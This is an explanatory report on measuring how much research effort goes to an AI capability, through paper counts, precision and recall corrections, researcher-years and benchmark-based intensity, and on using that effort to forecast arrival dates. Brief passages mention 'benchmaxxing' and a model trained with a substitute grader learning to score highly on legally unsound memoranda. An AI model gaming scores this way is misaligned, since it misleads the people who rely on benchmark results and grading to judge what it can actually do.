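# Measuring research attention to an AI capability and using it to forecast when the capability arrives

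## What research attention is and why it bears on arrival dates

Research attention means the people, papers, computing power, money and training data that companies and universities devote to improving one ability of AI systems. It is worth measuring when estimating how soon AI systems will gain a new ability, because developers spread their work very unevenly. They put a great deal into programming but very little into legal work, though lawyers also do most of their work on computers.

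Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) measured this contrast in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, using 43 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems) with 72,342 tasks in total. The benchmarks test AI agents, which are systems that carry out work in many steps, for instance in a web browser. The researchers had a language model match a sample of the tasks to job categories in a US government database, and human checkers agreed with its choices about nine times in ten. The tasks were overwhelmingly computer and mathematical work, mainly programming, a category that accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Legal work accounted for 0.3% of the examples and management for 1.4%, although the researchers classed 70% of legal work and 88% of management work as digital. The study excluded older tests made of single questions, some of which cover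 the neglected fields, so the real gap is probably somewhat smaller. But Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, found a similar pattern in research papers, where work on agents clustered on a limited set of occupational tasks.

Suppose no AI system can yet do a certain piece of legal work to a professional's standard, and a forecaster learns that hardly anyone has tried to build one that can. There are reasonable arguments for moving the expected arrival date later and for moving it earlier, and choosing between them requires defining some terms.

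### Capability, effort and share

A capability is something an AI system can or cannot do, stated so that observers can tell when a system has reached it. "Good at video games" is too vague to meet this definition. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers about an AI system beating novices in half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play, which comes much closer because it specifies the opponent, the pass mark and the amount of practice. The wording of a capability also determines which research counts. A forecaster who writes down "legal work" will count papers on contract review, case-law search and many other tasks, while one who writes down "negotiates a settlement" may find almost no papers.

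Research effort on a capability has a stock, which is all the effort researchers have already spent on it, and a flow, which is the effort they now add each year. A topic with 20,000 existing papers and 1,000 new ones a year has a stock that grows by 5% annually. A topic with 200 existing papers and 200 new ones a year doubles its stock within twelve months. The first topic gets five times as much attention per year, but knowledge could change faster in the second.

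Attention share is the part of all AI research effort that goes to one capability. If $E$ is the field's total effort in a year and $s$ is the share, the effort on the capability is

$$e = sE$$

and $e$ can rise while $s$ falls, provided that $E$ grows fast enough. AI research has grown fast enough for this to matter. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field, puts the number of AI publications at roughly 102,000 in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. Imagine a topic that had 2% of the papers in 2013 and 1% in 2024. Its share has halved, and someone looking only at shares would call it a topic in decline. Its yearly output has gone from 2,040 papers to 2,580, an increase of about a quarter. With a field that grew two and a half times over, a topic could have lost up to 60% of its share before its yearly count began to drop.

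Absolute effort matters more than share of effort for forecasting an arrival date, because a hard problem takes a certain amount of work to solve, however popular other topics become. Shares are still useful because they show how researchers and companies choose to divide their resources. A forecaster who can project the field's total effort can also multiply it by a capability's projected share to get the effort on that capability.

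A topic's share of research depends on the denominator, though. Stanford HAI reports that computer vision made up 22.4% of AI research in 2024. Its classifier can give one paper several topic labels, and 22.4% matches the 118,490 computer vision papers divided by all the labels, about 529,000 across the ten topics in its chart. Dividing by the number of publications instead gives 46%. Either denominator works for comparing years, as long as the forecaster uses the same one throughout.

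### Feasibility and arrival

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. They asked when each of 39 tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to, and told respondents to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to. Each respondent considered four tasks and gave three pairs of year and probability for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. For all but six of the tasks, the averaged curve reached a 50% chance of feasibility within ten years.

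The survey's definition yields a feasibility date, after which a well-resourced laboratory could build the capability within a year if it chose to. The arrival date is when a system with the capability exists. The two dates are less than a year apart if a laboratory starts as soon as the capability becomes feasible, but the gap can be any length if no laboratory sees a reason to build it. Widespread use may come later still. Grace and colleagues added the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" to their question about machines that outperform people at every task.

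A feasibility date depends on what researchers choose to work on, even though the question sets aside whether anyone would choose to build the system once it was feasible. One of the six slow tasks was installing the electrical wiring in a new house, for which the preprint of the survey, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives 17 years as the time to an even chance, or about 2040. A respondent could ignore whether any laboratory in 2040 would choose to build a robot electrician, but still had to consider the research done before then. By 2040 the robot has to be less than a year's work away, and it gets that close only if people have already solved whatever problems of grip, planning and perception stand in the way.

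Suppose a capability needs six more years of research at the present pace, and then some months to build. If the research continues from today, the capability becomes feasible in six years. If researchers drop the subject for four years and then resume, it becomes feasible in ten. Neither figure depends on the final decision to build. The delay could be shorter only through spillover, meaning improvement in one capability that comes from work aimed at others or at AI systems in general, which could do part of the six years' work during the pause.

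The survey did not specify this future effort. For the question on outperforming people at every task, respondents had to assume that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption", which leaves scientists free to choose their problems. The survey's question about halving research effort over the past decade concerned AI progress as a whole. Respondents therefore had to guess who would work on what, so an averaged date from the survey mixes opinions about difficulty with opinions about attention.

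Many of the survey's respondents may have been poorly placed to guess. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey's next round, notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its sample. These researchers know best where the companies direct their work. In that round, held in December 2024, the date for an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2047 to 2042. The date for an even chance of automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, was 2098. A survey date is thus a rough starting point that depends a good deal on how the question is worded.

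### Two opposite inferences from a shortage of effort

Little current work on a capability suggests slower progress on it, and an example from OpenAI supports this inference. In January 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to a complaint that GPT-5.2's prose was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of the older GPT-4.5. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he said that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited capacity it sometimes neglected one thing for another. A company's explanation of its own product's fault deserves some caution, but a chief executive has little to gain from inventing this one.

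The research organisation Epoch AI found a weaker sign of the same thing across many models. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* removes the general tendency of some models to do better than others on everything. The remaining variation is largely between developers. Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025 did well on agent tasks and comparatively poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI interprets this to mean that Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that this did not produce exceptional mathematical ability without separate investment. The pattern is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI presents it as just a bit of evidence.

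Past neglect supports the opposite inference, because if few people have ever worked on a problem, their lack of success is weak evidence that it is hard. When thousands of researchers have spent thirty years on an unsolved problem, they have already tried the easy approaches, so any solution must be further off. But if only three people have worked on a problem, for one summer, they would probably have failed whether it needed two years of work or two hundred. Their failure does little to rule out two years, so progress could be quick once serious work starts. GPT-5.2's prose is a small example. GPT-4.5 had already written better, so the newer model's weakness was not a sign that good prose was out of reach.

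The two inferences are compatible, because the case for slow progress rests on the flow of effort and the case for a quick solution rests on the stock. A capability with a small stock may be easy, but nobody will find out if the flow stays near zero. If the flow rises sharply, the small stock becomes a reason to expect early results. The answer to the forecaster's question about legal work therefore depends on how much research people do in the years ahead, which a count of past papers doesn't measure.

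Researchers may, however, have neglected a capability because it looked hard. In that case the shortage of effort is a sign of difficulty, and a forecaster has less reason to expect quick progress once effort increases. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern in their data largely to convenience, since developers favour fields where they can state a task easily and check the result automatically. That is a less discouraging reason than believing a problem intractable, but the lack of an automatic check still makes a capability harder to train as well as to test.

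### Benchmarks and training by trial and error

A benchmark has to stay fixed or nearly fixed so that developers can compare systems with each other and with last year's. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual design for reasoning tests, which Epoch AI now considers obsolete: text-only tasks, answers that are easy to grade, and problems that human experts can do in several hours. Its example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that is now saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the test hardly separates the leading models. A high score can also mislead. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* mentions "benchmaxxing", the practice of raising a model's scores while it still lags at the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

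Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, and a scoring procedure, often an ordinary computer program, scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely, and repeats this over many tasks. A set of tasks with its automatic scoring is called a reinforcement learning environment. Programming suits this method well because a program can run the model's code against a set of tests within seconds. No such test exists for a legal memorandum, so someone has to read it or developers have to build a substitute for the reader. A model trained with a substitute may learn to get high scores for legally unsound memoranda.

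Benchmarks and training environments both need tasks and a way to score them, so developers can use a benchmark for a new capability as a pattern for environments that train models on it. Wang and colleagues treat benchmarks as a main influence on what developers train agents to do, as well as a way of testing them. Epoch AI reports that companies also invest heavily in environments for particular industries. For a forecaster, this spending is part of research attention, though most of it never appears in a paper.

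The forecaster first counts papers and researchers, since those records are public, and then uses activity around benchmarks as a second measure of the same effort. Neither source fully captures what AI companies do internally, so the forecaster has to estimate the rest. From the stock and present flow of attention, the forecaster predicts where attention will go next and turns the result into a range of arrival dates, using formulas that weight each of the two inferences. The forecaster then checks that range against the record of how strongly progress has responded to research effort, and against the possibility that spillover will deliver the capability with nobody working on it. Learning from experience after deployment is a suitable capability on which to run the whole procedure, with numbers at every step. It is the ability of an AI system to keep improving through its own work once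 its developer has released it.

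## Counting papers and researchers

Before counting papers, the forecaster should write a rule for which ones count as research on the capability. Suppose the capability is drafting a commercial contract that an experienced lawyer would accept without changes. The rule would include a paper on generating contract clauses and exclude one on searching case law, but a paper on spotting risky clauses in an existing contract could reasonably be included or excluded. The forecaster should settle such cases before counting, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the rule that gives the expected answer.

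The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had to write such a rule for research on AI safety. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* broadly defines safety research as work aimed at making AI systems do their intended job in real use with few harmful side effects. Work on explaining a model's decisions counts, and so does work on unwanted bias. Most work on privacy does not, and neither does work that simply makes models more accurate, although an inaccurate model can be unsafe. Safety has to be the main subject of an article, and articles with an unclear subject are excluded. CSET staff tested the definition on real articles and revised it several times, but when a second researcher independently labelled 256 of the articles, the two labels agreed only 75% of the time, according to ETO's *Documentation* for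 its database of papers. A count of papers on a loosely defined topic therefore depends a good deal on who decides which papers belong.

The forecaster then chooses a corpus, the body of papers to search. New work appears quickly on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, and authors and volunteer editors tag every paper by subject. Conference proceedings contain only papers that reviewers accepted. They are few enough to classify one by one, but they leave out most of what researchers write. OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, covers journals, conferences and preprint sites in all fields, but its records are patchier. ETO merges OpenAlex, arXiv and other sources into a corpus of more than 280 million articles. Only 41% of them have an English abstract, so an English search can match the rest only by title, if at all.

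News items are a poor substitute for papers, because a burst of coverage raises the count without adding any research. *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) measures attention to human abilities with a collection that mixes papers with news items and blog posts, which suits its purpose because it also covers public interest in AI. For a neglected capability, a broad corpus of papers is usually better than one limited to AI conferences, since the few relevant papers may be in law or medical journals.

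### Selecting papers and checking the selection

The simplest way to select papers is to search titles and abstracts for keywords. Another is to use software to group papers that cite one another into clusters, then select whole clusters that deal with the topic. A third is to use a model that classifies each paper from its text. This can be a model trained on papers labeled by experts or a general language model prompted with the definition of the topic.

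Precision is the fraction of selected papers that are relevant, and recall is the fraction of relevant papers that the selection found. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) measured both for four ways of finding AI papers. One searched for 104 English and 35 Chinese terms that CSET staff had compiled by hand. Another compared each paper's text with descriptions of academic fields drawn largely from Wikipedia. The study tested the methods against the expert tags on arXiv, and then on papers from 13 leading AI conferences. A good method should find nearly all of the conference papers.

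| Method, as tested by Schoeberl and colleagues | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv | Recall on conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Similarity to field descriptions | 80% | 64% | 44% |
| Citation clusters | 89% | 72% | 76% |
| Classifier trained on arXiv tags | 89% | 87% | 81% |

The classifier did best, but the conference test overstates its performance because its training data included many of the conference papers. CSET's own keyword list missed half the papers at the field's main conferences, even though CSET's staff had spent considerable effort on it. Recall also varied with the corpus, so a forecaster can't apply a figure measured on arXiv to OpenAlex.

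Similar totals are weak evidence that two methods select the same papers. In a corpus of 72.6 million publications, the keyword search selected 2.5 million AI papers and the classifier 2.7 million, but only 55% of the keyword papers were also on the classifier's list. About five million papers were selected by at least one of the four methods, and 595,000 by all four.

Those tests concerned AI as a whole. Papers on a single capability are harder to identify accurately because they are rare. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of relevant papers and wrongly selects 1% of irrelevant ones. If 2,000 of 10,000 papers are relevant, it selects 1,600 of them and 80 irrelevant papers, so its precision, the share of selected papers that are relevant, is 95%. If only 100 are relevant, the same classifier selects 80 of them and 99 irrelevant papers, and its precision falls to 45%. A forecaster therefore needs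 to measure precision on papers the classifier selects from the corpus actually in use.

A practical answer is to search broadly and then have a language model judge the candidates. ETO does something similar to find papers on large language models. It narrows the corpus to AI articles, then has a language model summarise each one in a sentence and classify it from the summary. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* extends this kind of classification to papers on chip design. Combining older methods also works. *An ensemble approach for research article classification* merges the outputs of several models and text-matching rules, and finds about 97% of AI articles in a large citation database with a precision of 92%, though that result, too, is for AI as a whole.

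### Correcting the raw count

Let $N$ be the number of papers selected, $p$ the precision and $r$ the recall. About $pN$ of the selected papers are relevant, and these make up a fraction $r$ of all the relevant papers. The total number of relevant papers is therefore

$$R = \frac{pN}{r}$$

Suppose a search for contract drafting returns 1,000 papers from 2024, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 50%. Of these papers, 800 are relevant, and since the search found only half of the relevant papers, there are about 1,600 in all.

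Precision is easy to estimate: if a forecaster reads the abstracts of 100 randomly chosen hits and 80 are relevant, precision is 80%. Recall is harder because it depends on papers that the search did not return. Looking for them by reading random AI papers is impractical when fewer than one in a hundred is relevant. The usual solution is to gather relevant papers without using the keywords, for instance from the reference lists of survey articles or the programme of a specialist workshop, and count how many of them the search returned. If it returned 30 out of 60, recall is 50%. This estimate is probably too high, since papers that experts already know about tend to use the standard terms. Overestimating recall makes the corrected total too low.

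With a sample of 100 hits, precision could plausibly be from 72% to 88%, and with a sample of 60 known papers, recall could plausibly be from 37% to 63%. Together, these ranges imply a total of roughly 1,200 to 2,100 papers. Most of the uncertainty comes from recall, so extra hours are better spent finding more known papers than reading more hits.

The forecaster then reports the absolute count, the share of all AI papers and the growth rate. If the corpus is the one Stanford HAI used, which has 258,000 AI publications from 2024, the share is 0.6%. If the same search found 800 papers from 2023, and precision and recall were the same in both years, growth is 25% with or without the correction, because the correction multiplies both counts by the same factor. All AI publications grew by 6.3% over the same period, so the share on contract drafting rose.

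### Counts that already exist

A forecaster can first look for an existing count. Stanford HAI takes its papers from OpenAlex and labels them with a program that matches titles and abstracts to some 15,000 computer science topics, then adds the broader areas to which those topics belong. Its latest figures, for 2024, include about 195,900 papers on machine learning, 53,000 on natural language processing, 34,200 on generative AI, 14,000 on multi-agent systems, 11,500 on logic and reasoning, and 5,000 on robotics. Its 37% share for machine learning is again a share of topic labels, not of papers. Because all these categories are fields and methods, a forecaster interested in contract drafting can learn little from them beyond the size of the field.

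ETO covers more specific subjects. Its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, on the 2026 refresh of its public dashboard, counts more than 130,000 English-language articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024, with output growing 886% over the period. It counts about 23,000 on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles, with growth of 165%. Nearly 200,000 articles concern AI in medicine, roughly 10% of all AI research in English. That implies about two million AI articles in six years, or some 330,000 a year, well above Stanford HAI's figure for 2024 alone. The main reason is probably that Stanford HAI counts AI papers within computer science, while ETO looks for them in every discipline. Dividing one organisation's topic count by the other's total would therefore produce a meaningless share.

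AI safety has been measured more often than any other topic, so it is a good test of how far such counts can be trusted. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, that annual output grew by 312%, and that safety made up about 2% of AI research. ETO reports that its safety classifier has a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. Correcting for both would reduce the count to about 41,000, because the classifier included more irrelevant articles than it missed relevant ones. However, ETO measured those rates on a set that included papers from safety-related workshops, so precision over all AI articles may well be lower, which would make the true number lower still.

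ETO's *AI safety* page has newer data, for 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 articles with American authors as 21% of the world total, so the total is about 56,000. That is just under 3% of roughly two million AI articles. Rounding in these figures could account for the apparent rise from 2%.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) since 2019. It defined safety more narrowly, putting fairness and most work on reliability in separate categories. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026.

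For 2019 to 2024, the years that both sources cover, the conference data contain 585 safety papers, about a hundredth of ETO's total. Safety papers' shares of all papers in the two sources are much closer, at 1.9% and just under 3%. ETO's count roughly quadrupled in the five years to 2023, while the conference count rose from 9 to 101 in four years. A broad definition like ETO's includes subjects that were already well established in 2019, so its count tends to grow more slowly. The conference growth rate is sensitive to small errors because it starts from nine papers. If nine more had been wrongly excluded from the 2019 count, correcting the error would halve the growth multiple. A forecaster who quotes a growth rate for safety research without stating the definition and corpus therefore gives readers almost no information.

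A different kind of study looks at how evenly researchers spread their work over all topics. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, whose latest version dates from January 2022, applied a topic model to AI papers on arXiv. A topic model is a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each paper as a mixture of those groups, so nobody has to list the topics in advance. From the mixtures one can calculate diversity. A simple measure, if $s_i$ is the share of topic $i$, is the effective number of topics:

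$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Ten equal topics give $D = 10$. If one grows to 55% and the others shrink to 5% each, $D$ falls to about 3, although all ten still exist. Klinger and colleagues used several measures and concluded that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in recent years. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics and had more influence, as measured by citations. Company researchers concentrated on methods that need large amounts of data and computing power, and worked less on other approaches, ethics and uses such as health.

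Stagnant diversity is a milder result than "narrowing" suggests. If diversity holds steady while the field grows, small topics as a group probably keep their share and gain papers each year. But the study's data end before most of the surge in work on language models, so they can't show whether the field has narrowed since. The finding about companies is probably more durable, because companies still have an incentive to work on what sells soonest.

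### What distorts a trend

Keyword drift is a change in what researchers call a topic, and it can make a growing topic seem to stagnate. CSET compiled its list of search terms in 2019 and 2020. The list includes "restricted Boltzmann machine" and "support vector machine" but not "language model" or "transformer", the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. So the search finds a recent paper on language models only if the abstract also uses a term on the list.

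Suppose the search for contract drafting returns 1,000 papers in both an early year and a later one. Precision holds steady at 80%, but recall falls from 50% to 40% because newer authors use newer words. The true number of papers has risen from 1,600 to 2,000, while the raw count hasn't changed. Drift can also exaggerate growth, when a term becomes fashionable and authors attach it to unrelated work. If hits double from 1,000 to 2,000 while precision falls from 80% to 50% and recall stays at 50%, the true number has again risen from 1,600 to 2,000, but the raw count has doubled.

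When terminology changes over time, the forecaster can measure precision and recall separately for an early year and a late one, and can search every year's papers for the terms used in any period. Language models and citation clusters depend less on particular words, but clusters can miss neglected subjects. CSET's map of science includes only clusters with at least 50 papers, and a new or tiny topic may have fewer.

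A count of papers over time has to use the same version of its method throughout. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes how ETO changed its classification of research fields and dropped a large commercial source of papers. ETO's total of 45,000 safety articles predates this revision, so the difference between that total and the post-revision figures doesn't measure growth.

Conference schedules inflate or deflate paper counts over short periods. NeurIPS takes place late in the year, so the LessWrong post's figures for 2026 cover only two of the three conferences. The number of safety papers rose 34%, from 744 in 2025 to 999 in 2026, and the rise would have been larger with NeurIPS included. Safety papers' share of accepted papers, which rose from 6.1% to 8.3%, is a more reliable comparison because the three conferences have similar proportions of safety work. On arXiv, authors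 tend to post papers around submission deadlines and acceptance dates, so a jump from one quarter to the next may be due only to the timing of those dates. Comparing full twelve-month periods, or the same conferences in successive years, removes most of the distortion.

Counts for recent years are also too low because databases take time to add papers. ETO's rule of thumb is that the latest two years may be materially incomplete. A forecaster who ignores this will think that interest in almost every topic has recently fallen. Forecasters can leave those years out or use arXiv for them, where papers appear within days. Duplicates inflate counts, since the same work may appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article. ETO merges records that match on details such as title, abstract, references and year, and anyone who combines sources by hand needs a similar rule.

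Papers that discuss a topic without advancing it inflate the count. A paper may be entirely about contracts, and so pass the relevance test, but only run an existing chatbot on a few examples or discuss what lawyers think of it. Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, report that a 2019 workshop on measuring AI considered whether software could separate papers with new ideas from those that extend existing methods. The participants also agreed that marginal improvements are often important contributions, so counting only the striking papers would be a mistake.

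A workable compromise is to read 100 relevant papers and count those that offer a method, a dataset or a result that someone building the capability could use. If 40 do, then about 640 of the 1,600 papers on contract drafting advance the capability. The forecaster should report both totals, since the larger one indicates how many people are interested and might do such work later.

Unpublished company work makes the count too low, probably by a growing amount. Stanford HAI attributes 11.5% of AI publications in 2024 to industry, excluding those with unknown affiliations. Industry contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only 6 of the top 100 of 2024, even as its share of notable new models grew. A forecaster can correct for this by using other evidence, such as hiring, to estimate company effort separately. Adding the same percentage to every topic would be wrong, because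 a neglected capability gets less than its proportional share if unpublished work is as concentrated as the published work that Klinger and colleagues examined.

### From papers to researcher-years

Forecasting progress requires an estimate of research effort, which paper counts measure only indirectly. The usual unit of effort is the researcher-year, one person working full time for a year. One way to estimate researcher-years is to start by counting distinct authors. If the 1,600 papers on contract drafting have five authors each, they contain 8,000 author names. If the average person appears on 1.6 of the papers, there are 5,000 people, and if they spend a fifth of their time on the subject, they supply 1,000 researcher-years. Database errors can make the count of people too high or too low. ETO warns that its records may split one author across several versions of a name, which raises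 the count, but 21% of its articles list no author, which lowers it.

Fractional authorship uses publication data instead of a guess to estimate how researchers divide their time. Each author of a five-author paper gets a fifth of it. A researcher with four such papers in a year has 0.8 of a paper, and if one of the four is on contract drafting, that topic accounts for 0.2 of a paper, or a quarter of her output. The forecaster credits the topic with a quarter of her research time and adds up the shares for all researchers. The method assumes that co-authors contribute equally and that papers take similar amounts of work, which is often false for an individual but less of a problem over thousands of people. Ready-made tables rarely use fractional authorship. ETO's *Documentation* for its dashboard explains that an article with authors in Texas and Tokyo counts once for the United States and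 once for Japan, so adding up the countries counts some articles twice.

The quickest conversion multiplies the number of papers by the time per paper:

$$e = R \times t$$

If five authors each spend three months on a paper, $t$ is 1.25 researcher-years, and 1,600 papers represent 2,000 researcher-years. This is double the estimate from counting distinct authors, though the assumptions behind both are reasonable.

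AI safety has a direct headcount that can serve as a check. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts the equivalent of 620 full-time technical staff at safety organisations in 2025. An older model fitted to earlier headcounts had predicted 484, which was 22% too low. The three machine learning conferences accepted 744 safety papers that year, so dividing staff by papers gives 0.8 researcher-years per paper. This is close to what one might guess, but only by coincidence, because people outside the headcount wrote most of the papers. Only about a quarter of the conference safety papers have a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder, and in 2026 the figure was 150 out of 954.

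If the 620 staff wrote a fifth of the 744 papers, each paper took about four researcher-years. That is high, partly because such staff also write reports, blog posts and workshop papers, which the conference count omits. The time per paper could reasonably be anywhere from well under one researcher-year to about four, depending on how much other work we count as part of it.

Any estimate of effort is therefore uncertain by about a factor of three in each direction. For contract drafting, with one researcher-year per paper as the central guess, the range is 500 to 5,000 researcher-years. The uncertainty in the number of papers is small by comparison, so another week spent improving the search would barely narrow this range.

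Growth in effort is much easier to estimate, because the time per paper cancels out when the forecaster compares two years, provided it stays constant. But it may fall if AI tools speed up writing or researchers split their results into smaller papers, and then the paper count rises faster than the effort. For example, if the number of papers on a topic rises by 25% while the time per paper falls by 20%, the total effort stays the same.

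## Using benchmarks to measure where effort goes

Benchmarks offer a second way to estimate the effort on a capability. Researchers with a new method for drafting contracts have to show that it works better than older ones, usually by reporting its score on a benchmark that others have used. Their paper names the benchmark, as do blog posts and news items about the paper, and a forecaster can count these documents. Most benchmarks have distinctive names that stay the same for years, so keyword drift affects this count less than it affects a search by topic.

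Research intensity means the attention a capability receives, estimated from activity around the benchmarks that test it. A forecaster can count the documents that mention each benchmark, which indicates how much people use it. Another option is to count the test tasks in each field, which indicates how much test material people have built, even if hardly anyone has used it since.

### From benchmarks to abilities and work tasks

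In *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021) counted documents to find which occupations AI research was most likely to affect. Earlier researchers had fitted trends to benchmark scores, but scores often jump when a new technique appears. They also have no common unit, so nobody can say whether 100 extra points in a video game are more progress than a slightly better translation. Document counts are roughly comparable across benchmarks.

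Tolan and colleagues assembled 328 benchmarks, covering subjects from image recognition to robot navigation. They searched for each one in AI Topics, an archive of papers, news items and blog posts run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They then turned each year's counts into shares that add up to 100% and averaged the shares over several years. If $n_{iy}$ is the number of documents on benchmark $i$ in year $y$, and there are $Y$ years, its intensity is

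$$b_i = \frac{1}{Y}\sum_{y}\frac{n_{iy}}{\sum_k n_{ky}}$$

Averaging shares instead of raw counts keeps the most recent years, which have the most documents, from dominating the result.

Few benchmarks resemble paid work, but some require the same abilities. A program that plays Go or poker well needs memory, planning and learning, as many jobs do. Tolan and colleagues therefore connected benchmarks to work through 14 cognitive abilities, drawn from research on human psychology, animal cognition and AI. A group of AI researchers marked the abilities that each benchmark absolutely requires. Six annotators from several disciplines did the same for 59 work tasks, in two rounds with a discussion in between. An ability counted as required for a task if at least two annotators chose it. Writing letters or e-mails, for example, required comprehension and communication. Calculating prices required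 only quantitative and logical reasoning, and standing required none of the 14.

The marks form two correspondence matrices, which are tables of ones and zeros. In an earlier paper from the same group, Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues (2020), in *Does AI Qualify for the Job?*, set out the calculation:

$$a = Rb, \qquad t = Wa$$

The vector $b$ lists the benchmark intensities. $R$ has a row for each ability and a column for each benchmark, so $a$ gives an intensity for each ability. $W$ has a row for each work task and a column for each ability, so $t$ gives an intensity for each task. When a benchmark or task requires several abilities, the model divides that benchmark's or task's weight equally among them.

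Suppose there are only three benchmarks. An image recognition test gets 60% of the documents, a question-answering test 30% and a negotiation game 10%. Image recognition requires visual processing, question answering requires comprehension, and the negotiation game requires both comprehension and social interaction. With the abilities in that order, the calculation is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0.5\\0&0&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.3\\0.1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.60\\0.35\\0.05\end{pmatrix}$$

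Now take three work tasks. Inspecting goods for damage requires visual processing, reading a contract requires comprehension, and settling a dispute requires comprehension and social interaction:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.60\\0.35\\0.05\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.60\\0.35\\0.20\end{pmatrix}$$

Settling disputes scores 0.20, four times the score for social interaction, because the formula averages the two abilities. That score is too high for forecasting arrival dates, because a system that understands every word of a dispute but can't deal with the people in it will still fail. A forecaster should also look at the lowest ability score, which is 0.05.

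The result also depends heavily on the annotators. If they decide that question answering requires social interaction too, because the system must guess what the questioner wants to know, that one changed mark raises the score for social interaction from 0.05 to 0.20, even though the research itself hasn't changed.

The same matrices can be used in reverse to find which benchmarks deserve more effort if AI is to do a particular job. Suppose the job consists only of settling disputes, with half the weight on comprehension and half on social interaction. Multiplying these weights by $R$ gives half to the question-answering test and half to the negotiation game. The negotiation game should then get 50% of the effort, but it gets 10%. When Martínez-Plumed and colleagues did this with real tasks and benchmarks, they found very low correlations between the benchmark intensities the tasks called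 for and the actual intensities. They recommend the model for setting research priorities and do not claim that it predicts progress.

### High and low intensity from 2008 to 2018

Tolan and colleagues found the highest intensity for visual processing, attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Navigation scored low, and social interaction and metacognition (awareness of what one knows and how reliable one's thinking is) scored close to zero. They suggest that good tests of social behaviour were lacking and that the problem was too hard for the AI systems of the time. They also note that robotics benchmarks are difficult to build and maintain.

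Over the decade, the share of research effort going to visual processing and to attention and search rose, while the share going to planning, comprehension and quantitative reasoning fell slightly. Tolan and colleagues point out that absolute effort on all the abilities was growing, since investment in AI was doubling every one or two years.

They warn that research intensity is "not necessarily a good proxy of future AI progress", because breakthroughs do not always come where researchers work hardest and some popular lines of research may be dead ends. In their own data, comprehension was losing share in the years just before large language models transformed it. Their estimates for occupations still assume that high intensity leads to practical applications fairly soon. They also observe that researchers move towards problems where they believe a breakthrough is near or has just happened.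 High intensity may therefore be a result of progress, so a forecaster who sees intensity and progress together can't conclude that the effort came first.

Tolan and colleagues checked their counts against Google Trends, which measures how often people search for a term. The rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 would mean that both sources put the benchmarks in the same order. It rose to 0.68 when they left out benchmarks with no measurable search interest, which made up more than 80% of the total. The check therefore gives some support to the ranking of popular benchmarks but very little to the ranking of obscure ones, which matter most to someone studying a neglected capability.

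### Counting test tasks

In the study of agent benchmarks described earlier, Wang and colleagues counted tasks instead of documents. They matched a sample of 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks to a list of 1,016 occupations. Besides the shortage of legal and management tasks, they found that only 0.7% of the examples were in architecture and engineering. They class 71% of the work in that field as digital, so a lack of computer work can't explain the low share.

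They found a similar imbalance in skills. The benchmarks concentrated on getting information and working with computers, which account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment after weighting each occupation by how much the skill matters in it. Few benchmark tasks involved interacting with other people, although most jobs do.

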